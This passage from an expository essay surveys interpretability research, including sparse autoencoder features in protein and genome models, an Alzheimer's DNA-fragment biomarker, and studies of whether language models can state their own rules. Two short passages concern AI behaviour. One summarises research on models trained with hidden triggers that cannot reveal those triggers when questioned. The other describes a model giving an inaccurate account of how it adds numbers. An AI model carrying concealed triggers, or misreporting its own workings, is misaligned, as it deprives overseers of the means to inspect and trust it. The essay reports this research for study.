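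Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, applied one to ESM2, a language model that learned from protein sequences instead of text. For each amino acid in a protein, ESM2 has an internal state of 1,280 numbers. A single one of these numbers usually takes part in representing many unrelated things, so little can be learned by reading them one at a time. The autoencoder instead rewrites the state as a sum of patterns from a much larger stock:

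state ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆₀ × pattern₄₀₉₆₀

Each pattern is itself a list of 1,280 numbers. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on are never negative, and researchers call each one a feature. In a common version of the method, training adjusts both the patterns and the rule for choosing the weights so as to minimise

loss = squared error of the rebuilt state + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₀₉₆₀)

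The second term penalizes every active feature, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Hou and colleagues ended up with about 46 of 40,960 features active per amino acid. To interpret a feature, someone looks at the places where it is most active and works out what they have in common. Nobody has to specify the features beforehand.

*InterPLM* (2024) was an early application to ESM-2. It found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer, corresponding to as many as 143 known biological concepts. It also used features to find proteins whose database entries seemed to be missing a label.

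Hou and colleagues made one change to the standard method. They added a penalty that encourages neighbouring amino acids to activate the same features, because the working parts of a protein, called motifs, are often short runs of neighbours. They then took 270 experimentally confirmed motifs and measured how well each one's best-matching feature separated amino acids inside the motif from those outside it. The median AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for a standard autoencoder. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates such scores, so they left out motifs with little confirmed data to limit the effect.

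One feature was most active at the exact amino acid where a particular group of enzymes attaches a phosphate. Another matched 17 motifs, all at the tail end of a protein. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif there and in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. It evidently responds to some property of the ends of proteins, but that property has no established name.

These tests can only confirm features that match something biologists have already named. Hou and colleagues used a motif database with about 350 entries, but 6,421 of their features respond to short stretches of protein. Some of the unmatched features may be motifs that nobody has described. Others are less interesting, since about 400 respond almost entirely to a single kind of amino acid.

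### From a feature to a tested statement

Putting thousands of features into words is slow work for people. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* studied stability in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and found features for known stabilising amino acids and for some that nobody had characterised. It reports that naming such features still depends heavily on experts. Language models can do it faster. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in a recent protein model.

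A description of a feature can read well but be wrong, and a label that fits the examples someone looked at may not fit others. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore turns each proposed label into a prediction that could fail. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on other genomes and found that it picked out prophages cleanly in some, but was noisy or responded to the wrong regions in others. A classifier built on that feature alone scored 0.636, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used Evo 2's full internal state scored 0.680. "Prophage" is therefore a decent but inexact summary of the feature.

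A correct label also doesn't show what kind of rule the model has learned. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined two models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in biological databases, but the paper found little sign that the models had captured which genes control which. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off features in the same two models and compared the effects with those of experiments that silenced genes. The effects matched in direction 56.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. He concludes that the models encode which genes tend to be active together.

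Few new features have been confirmed in the laboratory. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present features as a source of hypotheses about how proteins work. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that fixing or removing key features raised the predicted activity of model-designed enzymes. Hou and colleagues likewise used features to design more stable proteins, but evaluated the designs by computer. The antibiotic researchers went further by identifying the parts of a molecule behind a high rating and then testing the compounds on bacteria and in mice.

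### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The clearest attempt to turn a model's internal activity into a usable statement comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Another company, Prima Mente, had trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fragments of DNA that dying cells leave in the blood, and used it to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from people without it. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how Goodfire's researchers worked out what information the model used.

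The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier research had linked to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine tracked DNA fragment length. The model's internal representation of length also curved most sharply near lengths with a known biological meaning. In a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, with about 147 base pairs on each spool, or 167 including the stretch that links it to the next.

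This suggested a rule people can state, roughly that Alzheimer's disease changes the lengths of DNA fragments from certain regions, and that unusually short fragments are especially informative. To test the rule without the big model, the researchers calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They combined the 11 most consistently useful ones in a weighted formula. It had an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study, while formulas based on methylation or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. Combining all three kinds of measure gave an AUC of 0.84.

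These figures are very uncertain because they come from only 25 people. The 95% intervals overlap a great deal, running from 0.56 to 0.95 for the length formula and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. The researchers fitted the formula to only 81 people from a single university's study. Goodfire accepts that fragment length could reflect how staff collected the samples rather than the disease, and it hasn't tested a biological mechanism. Goodfire is also a company reporting results about its own method.

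Even so, people can now argue about the rule. A biologist can measure fragment lengths in another thousand patients, or check whether a delay in processing the blood shortens the fragments. She could not have planned either test from the output of a 7-billion-parameter model. As with the Goodfire formula, researchers could test how judges respond to grooming once people had named it.

### Asking the model

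Researchers can also ask a language model which rule it follows. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), Dane Sherburn, Bilal Chughtai and Owain Evans gave models texts sorted into two groups by a simple rule, such as whether the text contains a particular word. They picked rules that the models could apply reliably, including to unusual texts, and asked the models to state them. GPT-3 failed completely on seven of ten rules, even after further training on correct explanations. It could apply these rules but not state them, like a speaker who orders adjectives correctly but can't say how. GPT-4 did much better, so the failure was partly a limitation of an early model.

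*Connecting the Dots*, another 2024 study, by Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues, set a harder task because the model could no longer see the examples when it had to answer. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on separate input-output pairs, such as 4 and 14, for a function with a meaningless name. No training text defined the function. With no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning, the trained models could often give a definition such as 3x + 2, and could work backwards from an output to its input. A model trained only on distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated structures.

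Models can sometimes describe their own habits in the same way. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that a model trained to choose risky gambles, on data that never described the choices as risky, afterwards described itself as inclined to take risks. They also trained models whose behaviour changed only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models could sometimes indicate that they had a trigger, but couldn't produce it when asked directly. Questioning a model may therefore fail to reveal the condition in cases like the student that favoured wolves only after being told it was ChatGPT, even though the condition is what an inspector most needs to learn.

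In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Goldberg's formulas. They trained GPT-4o to make choices, such as between two flats, according to randomly generated weights for features like natural light and quiet. When asked how much each feature mattered, the model gave weights that corresponded well to the ones it had learned. Training it on correct answers to such questions made its reports more accurate, even for choices it had not been trained to make. The model described its weights better than people often can, since presumably few of Goldberg's psychologists could have listed their eleven weights.

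### When the description doesn't match the method

A model can also state a correct rule that it isn't using. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the steps inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer. The other worked out the last digit, using something like a stored table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

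The training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1 but no description of the two calculations, which the model developed during training. The model's explanation was a plausible account of how people add. People make the same kind of mistake. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they chose it.

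How much this matters depends on what the statement is for. The school method is enough for someone who wants to learn addition, since it gives the same answers as the model. But predicting when the model will make mistakes requires knowing the method it actually uses, because its rough estimate may fail on numbers where carrying would not. Similarly, "add and take the remainder" completely states the rule followed by the network that added modulo 113, but doesn't describe the dials it used.

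In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can report their internal states. Lindsey added the concept vector for a word to a model's activity mid-conversation, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the addition and named the word about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an addition when Lindsey had made none. The result depended on the vector's strength and the layer where it was added. So the model had some access to its internal states, but Lindsey tested only concepts that already had words.

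John Hewitt and colleagues (2025) tried giving models words for concepts that may have none. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, they added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples of answers that show the concept. They then asked the model what the word meant. To check the definition, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. This test is close to the standard for articulation used here, except that the definition is given to a model instead of a person. Some definitions passed without explaining the concept to a person, because the model had offered a word that looks unrelated to the concept but has the same effect on its behaviour.

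All these experiments use rules that the researchers could state, because otherwise they couldn't have marked the answers. If nobody knows the rule, researchers have to test the model's statement of it like any other hypothesis, by giving it to someone else and seeing how well that person predicts new cases with it.

### Rules that have no short statement

Some rules may resist words for a simpler reason, which is that every accurate statement of them is too long. Anyone who shortens a statement has to give up some accuracy, and the list of 2.7 million adjective pairs, at one bit each, shows how the two trade off. A rule that is wrong for a share e of the pairs still needs a list of its exceptions, and the most compact list takes

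number of pairs × [−e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂ (1 − e)] bits

| Complete statement of the order | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| A list of every pair | 2,700,000 |
| A short rule that is right for 90% of pairs, with its exceptions | 1,270,000 |
| A short rule that is right for 99% of pairs, with its exceptions | 220,000 |
| A ranking of all 2,341 adjectives, if every pair followed it | 23,000 |

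Even when a rule is right nine times out of ten, a complete statement of the rule and its exceptions is almost half as long as the raw list. In practice people keep the short rule and drop the exceptions, so they lose accuracy mainly in the unusual cases. Novices using Biederman and Shiffrar's one-page sheet, for example, would still have made too many mistakes for a hatchery.

The differences between men's and women's retinas are another example. By the earlier calculation, matching the best network would take about eighty independent features, each as strong as the strongest that Delavari and colleagues found. Twenty would give an AUC of 0.83, and five only 0.68. A doctor could remember five features, but a weighted list of eighty small differences is hardly something a person can understand, even though a computer can use it. Hou and colleagues selected 1,404 features to predict how stable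 a protein is. Each might have a good description, but nobody could apply them all by hand.

Most conceivable rules have no short statement. Seven yes-or-no inputs allow 2¹²⁸ different rules, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ statements shorter than 100 bits, so in any language those statements can cover less than one rule in 250 million. This count is weak evidence about learnable rules, because most of the rules it includes are arbitrary tables that no person or network could learn from a sample of cases. If a model generalises well from limited data, the rule it follows must have some regularity, and so can be stated more briefly than a full table, though the statement may still be far too long for a person.

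The main reply is that a rule's length depends on the concepts the listener already has. The ranking of adjectives takes 23,000 bits for someone who has to learn every position in it. Someone who can already judge how subjective a word is can get a similar ranking from one sentence, "put the less subjective word nearer the noun", though the earlier tests showed that this rule is not very accurate. Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet was brief because people already know what "convex" means. Newton could state his law in a line because he had a concept of force. Without that concept, an astronomer would need separate rules for planets, tides and falling apples.

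On this view, people can be sure only that a rule cannot be stated in the words they have now. The histories of science and mathematics give this view some support. It also fits Schut and colleagues' suggestion that a new chess concept may need a new term.

A new concept can shorten the statement of a rule, but whatever the statement leaves out has to be taught with the concept. This saves effort overall only if the concept is useful in many rules, as force and subjectivity are. A word for one cluster of brightness values in one hospital's X-rays would be useful in too few rules to save effort. Some concepts may also be teachable only through examples. If grandmasters agreed on a name for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre and others like it, a coach could tell a student to look for such a manoeuvre, but only if the student had already worked through the puzzles.
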